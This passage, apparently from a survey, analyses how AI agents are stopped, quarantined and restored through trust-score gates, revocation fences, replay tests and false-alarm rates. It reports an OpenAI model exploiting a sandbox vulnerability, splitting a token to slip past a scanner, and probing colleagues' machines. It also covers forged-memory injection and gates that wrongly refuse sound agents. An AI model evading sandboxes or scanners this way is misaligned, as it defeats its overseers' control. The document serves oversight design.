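Anthropic's measurements also cast doubt on handing the decision to a person. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no warning, whereas a user who takes over after three blocks in a row knows something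 is wrong. The study did not measure what people do after such a warning, and it is Anthropic's evaluation of its own product.

Neither limit makes an agent dormant. A Codex user can immediately start another turn with the same permissions, and Claude Code's agent keeps working under closer supervision. But at the hospital at three in the morning, nobody is at the keyboard to start a new turn or answer a request for approval. Either limit would leave the reminder service down, so whether it alerts the technician on call matters more than which limit is used.

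### A compromised colleague or a human order

An agent may have to stop because of something that happened to another agent. When agent A has delegated to B and B to C, Khan and Syed's gate checks the condition of the agents above C, as far as policy considers it relevant to C's request. In their worked cases, which are not measurements, C can read but not write if A is reported as degraded. If C itself takes in malicious text, it loses write access on that task and the gate also reassesses B, while unrelated tasks continue.

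The same rules can stop a sound agent when the monitoring fails. If the record of A's condition is missing or out of date, the gate refuses the write by default, because missing data must not count as evidence that A is sound. Khan and Syed accept that this reduces availability. At a company where many agents depend on one monitoring service, an outage of that service would make all of them read-only at once.

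A person can also order a stop regardless of any score. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but it does not define a safe state in enough detail for an engineer to know what to build.

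Perez also describes a June 2026 order in which the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages by 1 July. An agent built on either model would have stopped working until access returned, however good its record. An operator who plans only for dormancy imposed by its own gate will be unprepared when a supplier withdraws a model.

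### Whether silence is evidence

An idle agent is not dormant, since it holds all its privileges and can use them the moment a task arrives. Some designs nevertheless count inactivity against it. Microsoft's deduction for idle agents comes from this formula:

$$\max\big(0,\ 2 \times (\text{idle days} - 7)\big)$$

The guide calls this a daily loss, but its stated maximum of 46 points by day 30 is only correct if the formula gives the total loss so far. Subtracting the result every day would remove 552 points by then.

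Microsoft limits how far inactivity can lower an agent's score so that planned downtime does not lock agents out. A Verified Partner cannot fall below 700 points this way, and a Trusted agent cannot fall below 500, so neither can become dormant through inactivity alone. The guide is less clear about lower tiers. Its general rule keeps an agent within its current tier, but both of its examples allow a fall of one tier. If Probationary agents followed the examples, one with a score just above 300 could be suspended only because it was idle.

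*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026), a proposed internet standard that expired on 6 October 2026, requires each agent to broadcast a signed sign of life, or heartbeat, at least every two minutes. After five minutes without one, other agents mark it "SUSPECT" until they receive a valid heartbeat. A maintenance notice suspends the heartbeat rule for up to an hour. Independent scanners also examine the agent's output. An agent can miss two scans with no penalty beyond the normal decay of its score. If it misses more than two, its score takes a penalty and decays twice as fast.

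Silence in several places counts for more. If an agent sends nothing for five minutes in two or more of the settings where it works, its score drops by 40 per cent, and a score below 0.4 means quarantine. A separate rule quarantines any suspect agent whose silence in two settings is confirmed. A network failure of just over five minutes could satisfy both parts of that rule, so it could quarantine a perfectly sound agent. (Each observer computes these states for itself. An agent that one observer has quarantined may still be working for another, so Pelto's quarantine is closer to a warning than to dormancy.)

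Silence is evidence of an attack only if compromised agents go silent more often than sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{compromised}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{compromised})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{compromised})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{sound})}$$

Suppose one agent in a thousand is compromised, and that on any night a compromised agent has a 20 per cent chance of going silent and a sound agent has a 2 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and they favour the theory that silence is a sign of compromise. Even so, silence raises the probability of compromise only from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. Stopping the agent on that evidence alone would make sense only if failing to stop a compromised agent did about a hundred times as much harm as stopping a sound one.

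The ratio may also be close to 1, or below it. An attacker who wants to use an agent has good reason to keep its heartbeats going, and Pelto concedes that the protocol cannot fully prevent this. The hospital agent acts only when something breaks, so it is silent on nights when nothing does. A missing heartbeat is much better evidence that the agent has crashed or lost its connection, and that justifies alerting someone. Letting an idle agent's credentials expire is also sensible whatever the silence means, because the agent isn't using them and can apply for new ones.

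### What continues after a stop

Missing heartbeats cause another problem when the gate stops an agent on purpose. Operators often run a watchdog, a small program that restarts another program when that program's heartbeats stop. A watchdog at the hospital would therefore restart the quarantined agent. To prevent this, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that before stopping an agent, operators disable any task that the loss of its signal would trigger.

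The gate then refuses all new tool calls. Tools that are already running are harder to stop. Khan and Syed's design does not cancel operations in progress. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents and found that a task reported as stopped could leave its underlying process running. Their experiments do not establish how often this happens.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) found a similar weakness in his own harness, the program that runs a model's tool calls and returns the results. The harness passed a test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the wider checklist item, which requires a stop to take effect everywhere. Joshi was the only rater, though he had little reason to exaggerate his own harness's failures.

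*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a system that revokes a compromised agent's identity in a shared registry and then stops renewing the agent's short-lived certificate, so later connections fail. Revocation takes effect immediately only if the other side checks the registry whenever it validates a certificate. A connection already open may need to be closed separately, because neither side has a reason to check the certificate again.

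Scheduled jobs and queued messages can outlive both the process and the credential. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why three reassuring signals are not enough:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system acknowledges a cancellation | A service accepted the request to cancel | The underlying work or its subtasks finish anyway |
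| The agent's process exits | One process ended | Remote tasks, queues and timers carry on |
| The issuer revokes a credential | The issuer no longer accepts it | Work that a service accepted earlier goes ahead |

One remedy is to move the check to the system where the effect would take place. Each grant of authority carries a version number. To stop an agent, the issuer retires the current number, and every receiving system installs a "fence" that rejects requests that rely on the retired number. A message that has waited in a queue for six hours then fails on arrival, even if nobody found and deleted it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which studies the gap between stop commands and their effects in agent frameworks, compares such a fence with the counters that distributed databases have long used to reject writes from a server that has lost control.

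Zhu and Wang checked this with 17 test cases. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the authority at the issuer without fencing the receiving system. The action was rejected in runs that both retired the authority and fenced the receiving system, and in tests involving a restart and an out-of-date process. The tests used no outside services, so they confirm that the logic works but not that real suppliers will install fences.

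Delegated helpers need more care than a queue because they may also work for other agents. If the hospital's billing agent uses the same helper as the stopped appointment agent, shutting the helper down would interrupt legitimate billing work, but leaving it running would let it continue tasks on the appointment agent's authority. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the helper may keep working only if the system formally transfers its work to an authority that is sufficient on its own and excludes the stopped agent's.

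Finally, the operator needs to know whether the stop succeeded. Zhu and Wang allow three answers: everything is accounted for, something is still live, or nobody can tell. A timeout never counts as success. If the agent has handed a batch of text messages to a phone company that offers no way to query or recall them, nobody can tell whether the stop succeeded.

### What to keep

Stopping an agent should not destroy the evidence of what it did. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes software that manages agents and writes a final audit record at the end of each stop. *Safe AI Evaluation* also proposes recording every task an agent starts, schedules or delegates, and keeping those records where agents cannot change them. Without such records, staff have to search every system the agent could reach to find what is still running.

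An agent's memory is worth keeping for the investigation, but not in a form the agent can simply reload, because it may still contain a planted instruction that caused the stop. The saved conversation can also be tampered with. All three coding agents that Li, Huang and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry in it as a genuine user message when they resumed. A dormant agent's files should therefore be kept as sealed copies that neither the agent nor anyone who has taken it over can edit.

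Task state means a list of the steps that are complete, under way or not yet begun. Joshi's harness logs each action with outside effects before running it, and this passed his checklist. If the harness logged only completed actions, a stop could come between an action and its log entry, and staff might repeat something that had already happened. Because the entry is made first, staff know to check whether the action took place.

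### Stopped halfway through a configuration change

Suppose the hospital agent, now in the Verified Partner tier, starts moving the booking service to a new database server at two in the morning. It has to close online booking, change the database address, restart the service and reopen booking. It has also asked a helper to make the same address change for the reminder service and scheduled that service to restart at six.

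The agent changes the booking service's address and then, at ten past two, tries to open the payroll. The gate quarantines it and refuses its next call, which would have been the restart. The agent now has no permissions, and under Microsoft's playbook the stop would count as complete. But the helper still has a valid credential and changes the reminder service's address. At six the scheduled restart goes ahead, and the reminder service begins reading a database that nobody has checked. By the fuller definition, the agent was not dormant at any time before six.

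If the gate had also stopped the helper and cancelled the restart, the agent would have been dormant, but patients still could not have booked. Dormancy applies only to the agent, so the service needs its own safe state. When a call cannot be cancelled, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* requires the system to record compensating actions or a limited repair plan. At the hospital, the gate saved the old address before the change, so a fixed program could restore it and reopen online booking within a minute.

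That repair works only because no appointment has reached the new database yet. If the agent had been stopped half an hour later, after booking reopened, restoring the old address would have hidden every appointment patients had made since. Completing the move would then have been safer than undoing it. Before the change begins, staff need to mark the step after which completing it is safer. They should also write the repair plan themselves, because a plan written by an agent that has just tried to open the payroll may be part of the attack.

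If the trigger had been milder, such as a score that slipped below a floor because of some misfiled tickets, the gate could have let the agent finish the move under a time limit and then stopped it. The gate could also block an agent from starting a multi-step change when its score is already close to the floor.

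## Reactivation: how a dormant agent returns to work

An agent earns trust by working, so an agent kept dormant by a low trust score cannot raise that score, and it stays dormant until something other than its own conduct changes. A designer can bring the agent back by letting time pass, repairing and testing it, letting it practise without live privileges, or having a person return it to work at a low tier.

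### A score with nothing to rise on

AgentCap's update rule shows the problem in numbers. Three anomalies in a row take an agent from 0.8 to 0.274 and into the sandbox. Since each normal outcome closes one per cent of the gap between the score and 1, the score after $n$ normal outcomes would be

$$t_n = 1 - 0.726 \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

The agent's trust score would pass the sandbox threshold of 0.3 after four normal outcomes and return to 0.8 after 129. But the agent cannot produce any normal outcomes, because Suresh and Gao's gate issues no permissions to a sandboxed agent. Its score can still fall, because the gate treats every refused request as an anomaly. If the agent keeps making requests, its score drops to 0.192, then 0.134, and continues towards zero. Suresh and Gao describe no way out of the sandbox, so the operator would have to devise one.

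Other formulas have the same problem. A plain Beta score doesn't change once counting stops. Microsoft's compliance window always covers at least the last 1,000 actions, so a stopped agent's violations never leave it. A sound agent stopped by false alarms can't be told apart from a faulty one, because neither can act to show which it is.

### Letting time pass

The simplest remedy is to let the score drift back by itself. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, an individual's draft for an internet standard, gives each agent five scores, for qualities such as reaching its goals and asking for human help at the right moments. While an agent is idle, each score moves towards a baseline of 0.5. At least half of the gap closes every 30 to 60 days, depending on the quality. With a half-life of 30 days, a score of 0.2 would rise to 0.35 after one month and 0.425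 after two. (The draft contradicts itself on this point. One rule forbids a score to rise without new evidence, and another has low scores improve towards the baseline.)

It makes sense for a dormant agent's scores to drift towards the middle, because old evidence, good or bad, becomes a poorer guide to the agent. But uncertainty is a bad reason to restore privileges, and in Sato's scheme the drift alone doesn't restore them. Software may only recommend more authority, and a person has to approve it. Before the software can do so, all five scores must reach thresholds that the operator sets, each must rest on at least 20 sessions, none may be declining, and 30 days must have passed without a strongly negative event. A dormant agent meets the 30-day condition by staying inactive, but if its scores were declining when it stopped, it needs new sessions to reverse the trend.

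Some formulas count the absence of trouble as good conduct. Microsoft resets an agent's behaviour component to 500 after 30 days without an anomaly. An agent in quarantine can hardly cause an anomaly, so an idle month could raise its behaviour score from zero to 500 and add 125 points to its total.

Rivaro's *Actor Governance* documents a commercial product that scores agents from 0 to 100. An optional recovery setting, off by default, raises an agent's score by half a point a day. With it on, an agent at zero would take 60 days to reach 30, and the product treats agents below 30 as a critical risk. If a bad model update caused the low score, the model will be just as bad after 60 days. Waiting helps only when the cause was temporary, such as an outage that made a sound agent's tasks fail.

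### Repairing the cause and replaying the failure

Staff would do better to find out what went wrong. If the weekend's model update caused the hospital agent's forty restarts, they would restore the old model. If the cause was an instruction hidden in the booking form, they would clear the agent's memory and filter the form. If the server really was failing, they would replace it, and the agent would need no repair.

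Staff then need to test the repair, and the record of the failure gives them a way to do it. They can feed Monday's log to the repaired agent in an isolated copy of the system and see whether it starts restarting the booking service again. A pass on this test is worth far more than a pass on ordinary work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unrepaired agent would repeat the failure in 90 per cent of replays and a repaired one in 1 per cent. One clean replay multiplies the odds that the repair worked by

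$$\frac{0.99}{0.10} = 9.9$$

Suppose also that the unrepaired agent reads an ordinary log correctly 98 per cent of the time and the repaired one 99 per cent. A correct reading then multiplies the odds that the agent has been repaired by only 1.01, and staff would need about 226 correct readings to learn as much as they did from the one replay. A score that adds the same amount for every success gives an ordinary reading as much weight as the replay.

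It is safer to make a clean replay a condition of returning and to let only live work raise the score. If replayed or simulated tasks also counted as evidence, the score would depend on how many tests someone chose to run. Under AgentCap's rule, 129 such tasks would bring an agent back to 0.8, and a computer might run them in an afternoon. Staff should also keep some of the recorded failures away from whoever makes the repair, because a repair can fit the known cases and miss similar ones. Even with this precaution, a replay will not expose a sleeper that detects the test.

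In shadow operation, the agent drafts actions without executing them, and staff compare the drafts with their own work. This produces evidence from current events. The agent needs only a copy of those events and no power to change anything, so it can do this while still dormant. The method is slow for rare tasks. If the hospital restarts a service three times a week, collecting fifty drafts takes about four months. Each draft also shows only the agent's first step, because the restart is not carried out and the agent has no result to respond to.

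### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company stopped a model and brought it back. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was trying it out in limited, monitored internal use.

In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

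OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other running machines in its user's area and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. A hospital might well quarantine an agent for this. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the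 safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

The replays tested the monitor more than the model. The model still attempted misaligned actions, and OpenAI restored its access because the safeguards now caught the serious ones. That is a reasonable basis for returning the model to work under close supervision, but it doesn't show that the underlying fault is gone. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, so some clean runs may have been luck.

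OpenAI's account gives no counts, no length for the pause and no outside check. It also reports no trust score for stopping or restoring the model. The case therefore supports using diagnosis, replay and limited access to return an agent to work, but it provides no evidence about using a trust score to do so.

### Ericsson's recovery rules

In Sharma and colleagues' design, a revoked tool is dormant and has to return in stages, going back through the same states it passed through on the way down.

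| Step | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Revoked to Restricted | A request to bring the tool back, an operator's approval, and a remedy for the root cause |
| Restricted to Monitored | Successful re-verification, an operator's approval, and a score of at least 70 |
| Monitored to Trusted | 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 |

This order addresses part of the evidence problem. A restricted tool can read, so it produces some behaviour before it regains any power to change the network. The 14 clean days cover real work because a monitored tool can write and execute. The middle step is the weak point because the tool regains all its write and execute privileges at once after a period of read-only access. The safety of this step depends heavily on how thorough the re-verification is.

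A tool that keeps failing faces a longer wait each time. After its $n$-th revocation, the minimum observation period in days is

$$7 \times 2^{\min(n-1,\,3)}$$

which gives 7, 14, 28 and then 56 days for every later revocation. The doubling is sensible, because each new revocation suggests that the previous repair did not work. If the observation period comes on top of the 14 clean days, the fastest possible return takes 21 days after the first revocation and 70 after the fourth. But Sharma and colleagues define the period as a minimum time in the Learning state, and a revoked tool returns through the Restricted state without ever entering Learning. Anyone who builds the system has to decide where the wait belongs.

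The design is also inconsistent about how easily a tool recovers from a mistaken restriction. Sharma and colleagues defend restricting too many tools partly by saying that a restricted tool resumes full operation at its next clean evaluation. Under their own table, however, it needs an operator's approval and 14 clean days unless automatic recovery is on. With it on, a policy change can take a restricted tool with a score of 80 through Monitored to Trusted in one pass. A revoked tool always needs an operator.

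A prototype carried out every change of state correctly. The simulation could not test whether the recovery rules restore access to tools at the right time, because each run covered 72 hours and a return to full trust takes at least 14 days.

### How much clean work is enough

An agent may take thousands of actions in fourteen days, or none, so some designs count actions instead of days. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns numbered levels to agents and data. An agent that mishandles data at one level loses access to that level but can still work with less sensitive data. A verifier, itself a language model, restores the level once a Beta estimate of the agent's reliability, based on its last 100 operations, exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. A promotion of two or more levels requires a longer record, such as 150 or 200 operations.

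If every operation has a weight of 1, an agent with 100 clean operations scores 101/102, or 0.990. With one violation among the 100 it scores 0.9804 and just passes, and with two it scores 0.971 and fails. An agent that commits a violation in 3 per cent of its operations still has about a 19 per cent chance of passing on any given 100 operations. Because the software can repeat the calculation at any time, such an agent is likely to pass eventually.

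SAFEFLOW also gives more weight to operations on sensitive data. This is reasonable, since careful handling of medical records is better evidence than careful handling of a public timetable. But it makes it harder for a demoted agent to return to its old level, because the agent now handles only less sensitive data. If each operation has a weight of 0.4, even 100 clean ones give only 41/42, or 0.976, so the agent can never pass on a window of that length. An operator has to choose weights that let a perfect record at the lower level reach the threshold.

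Designs also differ on how long old offences count. In SAFEFLOW, a violation stops counting after 100 further operations. Sharma and colleagues count revocations over a tool's whole life. Rivaro resets the violation count whenever an administrator releases an agent from quarantine. By default, it quarantines an agent at 20 violations and terminates it at 50. Without the reset, an agent released after its twentieth violation could go straight back into quarantine.

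The drawback of resetting the count is that if an administrator releases an agent each time it reaches 20 violations, its count never gets to 50. The trust score still reflects some of the offences, because each violation takes off one point and a clean interaction normally earns back only 0.2. An agent therefore needs 100 clean interactions to make up for 20 violations. Resetting the count also leaves the trust score unchanged, so an agent that entered quarantine with a score below 30 would still be a critical risk under the published thresholds when released.

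A combination would work better. An agent's recent violations could determine its current tier, while its lifetime number of stops could determine how long it must wait after the next stop. Rivaro already stores every decision in a tamper-evident history, so an operator would have the data for both.

### Twenty days to Standard, forty to Trusted

When a person reinstates a quarantined agent under Microsoft's guide, the agent's score becomes 300, the bottom of the Probationary tier. Under the same guide, an agent that follows policy after a violation recovers 10 points a day. At that rate, and with the tiers arranged as suggested earlier, the hospital agent would regain its privileges on this schedule.

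| Day | Score | Tier | Privilege regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Probationary | Reading logs, opening tickets |
| 20 | 500 | Standard | Restarting services |
| 40 | 700 | Trusted | Changing configuration |
| 60 | 900 | Verified Partner | Delegating work |

Microsoft's limits on daily gains and early promotions do not slow this schedule any further.

For the first 20 days, the agent only reads logs and opens tickets. It then regains the right to restart services, the task it got wrong, without having shown that it can now do it properly. Shadow restarts during those 20 days would test whether it can. The hospital could also require the agent to replay the Monday log without errors before day 20, which would protect patients better than a longer wait.

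The 300 points are also hard to reconcile with the weighted average that normally produces the score. A quarantine trigger takes 500 points off the behaviour component, so an agent that is perfect in every other respect has a calculated total of 875. If the software recalculated the total after reinstatement, the agent would return to the Trusted tier at once. Microsoft doesn't explain which number applies. An operator could treat the 300 as a ceiling that rises by 10 points a day, whatever the components add up to.

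### Registering again to shed a record

An agent that Microsoft suspends for a score below 300 has to register again, and it then starts with 600 points if it has a verified sponsor. A quarantined agent that a person has examined and reinstated returns with only 300. The re-registered agent starts in the Standard tier and, at 10 points a day, reaches the Trusted tier after 10 days, while the reinstated agent needs 40. The owner of a quarantined agent therefore has a reason to delete it and register it as a new one, which would start at 450 points even without a sponsor.

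The Ericsson design has a similar gap because it ties a tool's revocation count to the identifier the tool receives when it joins the network. If the owner removes the tool and enrols it again under a new identifier, the tool starts with a score of 100 and no revocations. It can then become trusted after seven days with at most one anomaly, whereas under its old identifier it would need two approvals and 14 clean days.

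Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the general problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people play a repeated game with strangers and can change their names freely. Anyone can escape a bad record by taking a new name, so such a record deters people only if newcomers fare worse than established members in good standing. Honest newcomers then suffer for offences they did not commit. Friedman and Resnick showed that no arrangement does much better than this while people can change names freely, and they proposed identifiers that each person could obtain only once.

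For agents, their result means that a new agent should not start above a reinstated one where new names are easy to get. Microsoft could do this by lowering the starting score from 600 to 300, but every honest new agent would then wait 20 days for the Standard tier. A single company has a less disruptive option because it controls the register and can make names hard to replace. It could attach the record to the human sponsor and the job as well as to the agent's name, so that a second appointment agent from the same sponsor would inherit the record of the first. Linking records this way is much harder in an open market.

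### What a new version should inherit

A new identity can be legitimate rather than an evasion, since a repair may change an agent so much that its old score no longer describes it.

A fresh copy with an empty memory, like DynaTrust's replacement agents, should get a clean record only if the fault was in the old agent's memory and not in the model. Until staff know where the fault was, they should treat the copy as the agent it replaced.

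It is harder to decide how much to trust an agent that returns with a new or patched model, because both the good and the bad evidence came from the previous model. Sato calculates scores for each registered identity, so on that rule alone a new model under an old name would keep the old scores, and with them trust that it has not earned. But if scores were completely reset, the owner of an agent with a bad record could clear it by changing a version number.

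One possible rule is to start the new version at the old agent's score or the score of a newly registered agent, whichever is lower. On Microsoft's scale, where new agents start at 600, the successor to an agent with 900 points would start at 600. The successor to an agent with 250 points would start at 250, which would leave it suspended and unable to improve. Staff could therefore raise its score to 300 once it has passed a replay of the earlier failures. Nobody would gain by replacing an agent to escape its bad record, but a thoroughly repaired agent could still leave suspension and improve its score.

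Frequent updates would still prevent a good agent from regaining the right to delegate. An agent whose score drops to 600 every two weeks and rises 10 points a day would never get past 740, which is too low to delegate. The hospital could waive the drop if the updated agent passes a fixed set of recorded tasks, but it would have to maintain that set and run it on each new version before putting that version to work.

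## False dormancy: how often a sound agent is stopped, and why

Most recovery rules assume that a stopped agent had something wrong with it. Ericsson's rules, for example, require the root cause to be fixed before a revoked tool can return, which is impossible if the tool was working correctly. How many stops are mistaken depends on how rare real faults are, as well as on how accurate the monitoring is.

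### False alarms and unnecessary precautions

Dormancy is false if the agent was working correctly when the gate stopped it, and justified if the agent was malfunctioning or under an attacker's control, even if it had not yet done any harm. The agent here includes its instructions and memory as well as its model, so it is justified to stop a sound model that is following a command hidden in the booking form.

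Operators also stop agents as a precaution, with no particular reason to suspect them. Suppose the hospital hears that a supplier's update has made other customers' agents restart services needlessly. It stops its own agent, tests it for a day and finds nothing wrong. The stop was reasonable given what staff knew at the time, but patients lose the same service as they would after a false alarm. To reduce the hours lost, operators can use a more accurate monitor to prevent false alarms and faster testing to shorten precautionary stops.

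False alarms and precautions are easy to confuse after a stop. Sharma and colleagues defend restricting sound tools on the grounds that they might soon fail. By that reasoning, no false alarm would count as an error, since any tool might degrade soon. A stop should count as a precaution only if someone recorded the reason for it beforehand.

### Why most stops can be false

Let $\pi$ be the share of agent-days on which an agent is compromised, $s$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of sound agent-days on which it raises a false alarm. The share of stops that are justified is then

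$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent is compromised on one day in 10,000, and that the monitor catches 99 per cent of those cases but also flags sound agents 1 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 agent-days, it would stop about one compromised agent and 100 sound ones, so only about 1 per cent of the stops would be justified. A company with 1,000 agents would stop about ten sound agents a day and one compromised agent every ten days.

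Even a monitor that caught every compromised agent would be wrong in about 99 per cent of its stops. To make half of the stops justified, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The share of justified stops also depends on what the monitor is looking for. Faulty updates and misread tickets are presumably more common than takeovers, and if one agent-day in 100 involved a fault of some kind, the original monitor would be right in half of its stops.

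A policy whose stops are justified only 1 per cent of the time can still be worthwhile if a missed dormancy does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false one. That could be true of an agent that can delete the appointment database but is very unlikely for one that only opens tickets, so a single stopping rule for both would be a poor choice.

A small daily chance of a false stop also adds up. If the days are independent, a sound agent with a 1 per cent chance each day has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false stop in 30 days. Under Microsoft's schedule, it would spend the 20 days after a false stop without the right to restart services.

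### What the published tests measured

Tests of agent monitors often count refused actions or failed tasks instead of stopped agents, so it is hard to check whether 1 per cent is realistic. Suresh and Gao ran their gate on harmless tasks as well as attacks. Of the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 79 without the gate and 76 with it, while GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer with the gate. On 51 harmless tasks built from InjecAgent, GPT-4o completed six fewer with the gate and GPT-5.4 three fewer. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of three tasks could be due to chance.

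Suresh and Gao also compared their defence with Progent, an earlier one in which a language model writes the policy while the agent runs. Progent's policies often allowed only the inputs that the model had anticipated and blocked legitimate calls with other values. As a result, GPT-4o completed 66 of the 97 tasks. Suresh and Gao wrote their own policies in advance from descriptions of the tasks. An operator has to write a policy for tasks that nobody has described yet, and so should expect more wrongful refusals than they found.

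An agent can continue after a refusal, because the gate returns its reason and the agent can look for another way to finish the task. Suresh and Gao do not report how many harmless tasks ended with the agent in the sandbox. DynaTrust's 2.2 per cent also counts tasks rather than agents. *To trust or not to trust* did count agents and found no false removals from teams that were not under attack, but its limit was so high that this result is unsurprising.

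Sound agents must run for a long time to show that false stops are rare. If a monitor stops no sound agent in $n$ agent-days, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the false-stop rate is about $3/n$ per agent-day. To support a claim of at most 1 false stop per 10,000 agent-days, an operator needs about 30,000 agent-days without one, or a month with 1,000 agents. The hospital, with a single agent, could never establish such a rate from its own records.

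### A score under a steady trickle of false alarms

When a gate acts on a running score, one false alarm may do little, so the effect depends on how quickly false alarms accumulate. In AgentCap, an agent's long-run average score is about 0.77 when 1 per cent of its actions count as anomalies and 0.39 when 5 per cent do, even if every anomaly is a false alarm. At 0.39, the gate has already withdrawn the agent's write privileges.

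The average understates the problem because the score swings around it, and AgentCap's sandbox has no described exit. What matters is how long a sound agent works before its score first falls below 0.3. If false alarms strike at random, the update rule implies an average of roughly 10,000 actions at 1 per cent and roughly 120 at 5 per cent. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would last about seven weeks in one case and less than a day in the other. (These times are arithmetic on the rule, not test results.)

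A fivefold increase in false alarms cuts the agent's working life to about one-eightieth. This is because sandboxing requires several alarms close together, and such clusters become much more common as the alarm rate rises. An operator could run a month-long trial without trouble, then repeatedly lose the agent to sandboxing after a change that makes the monitor slightly less accurate.

### Refusals that lead to more refusals

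The calculation above leaves out what the agent does after its score drops. If it requests something its score no longer allows, AgentCap's gate refuses and counts the refusal as another anomaly, even when the low score is the only reason for the refusal.

Under Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, one false alarm can quickly put a sound agent in the sandbox. Agents start with a score of 0.8, the minimum for making a payment. A false alarm lowers a new agent's score to 0.56. The gate then blocks its next payment because the score is too low, and the refusal counts as another anomaly, which lowers the score to 0.392. A second blocked payment lowers it to 0.274, and the agent is sandboxed. The monitor's error caused only the first of the three anomalies, since both refusals were due to the low score.

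A better record gives little protection, because one false alarm lowers even a perfect score to 0.7, and the agent can no longer pay. It then needs 41 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, and the new agent needs 79. An agent whose main job is paying bills will probably try to pay before then. If it retries two or three times after each refusal, its first false alarm will stop it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, that happens after about 100 actions instead of 10,000.

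An agent that reads the reason for the refusal and waits would avoid the spiral, but operators should not rely on that. It would be safer not to count a refusal against the agent when a low score is the only cause. The refused request shows that the agent is trying to do its job, and the gate has already prevented any harm.

Errors in the policy can also stop a sound agent. When Suresh and Gao checked a sample customer-service policy, they found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer's record, because the steps required beforehand conflicted with a rule against holding certain permissions together. An agent with a legitimate request to delete a record would have been refused every time, and three attempts would have put a new agent in the sandbox. Their analysis software found the conflict before deployment.

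*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), another design for a gate, also keeps a running count of denials. Approved requests do not reset it, so an attacker can't hide bad requests among good ones. But unless old denials expire, a sound agent's count can only grow. If the gate wrongly denied one request in 500, a sound agent with a lifetime limit of ten denials would reach it after about 5,000 requests. Counting only recent denials, as OpenAI's Codex does, lets an attacker make more bad requests before being stopped, but it avoids stopping a sound agent just because it has worked for a long time.

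### Emergencies and changed conditions

Monitors often check whether an agent is departing from its usual behaviour, and an emergency is a legitimate reason to do so. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an online economy in which agents with different owners write contracts and work together. Their system freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task, or whose output differs too much from its recent work. The freeze is a form of dormancy, because the agent can do nothing until human reviewers decide its case.

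Suppose a power cut at the hospital takes down 15 services, and the agent needs three calls for each one, to read the log, restart the service and check the result. With a limit of 40 calls, the agent would freeze at its 41st call with two services still down. That limit may be generous on an ordinary night, but it would stop the agent in the middle of an emergency. A separate limit for declared emergencies would help, as long as someone other than the agent declares them.

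To test for unusual output, software turns each output into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far that list is from the average for the agent's last 20 completed tasks. An output more than two standard deviations away counts as abnormal. Two models from different suppliers must agree before the agent freezes.

Ruan and Zhang expect each model to flag about 2.28 per cent of normal outputs. This is an assumption based on the upper tail of a bell curve, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing. If the two models made mistakes independently, both would flag the same sound output about once in 1,900 times. If they always agreed, that would happen about once in 44 times. In an emergency the rate is probably closer to one in 44, because both models compare the same unusual output with the same quiet week.

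A slow network can also stop a sound agent. Before AgentCity runs a task, it checks that the software is the version the parties approved. If the check takes longer than two seconds, the system treats it as a mismatch and blocks the task. Ruan and Zhang chose this so that nobody could get around the check by delaying it. But networks are slow during outages, when the work is often urgent. In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, a review that times out does not count as a denial.

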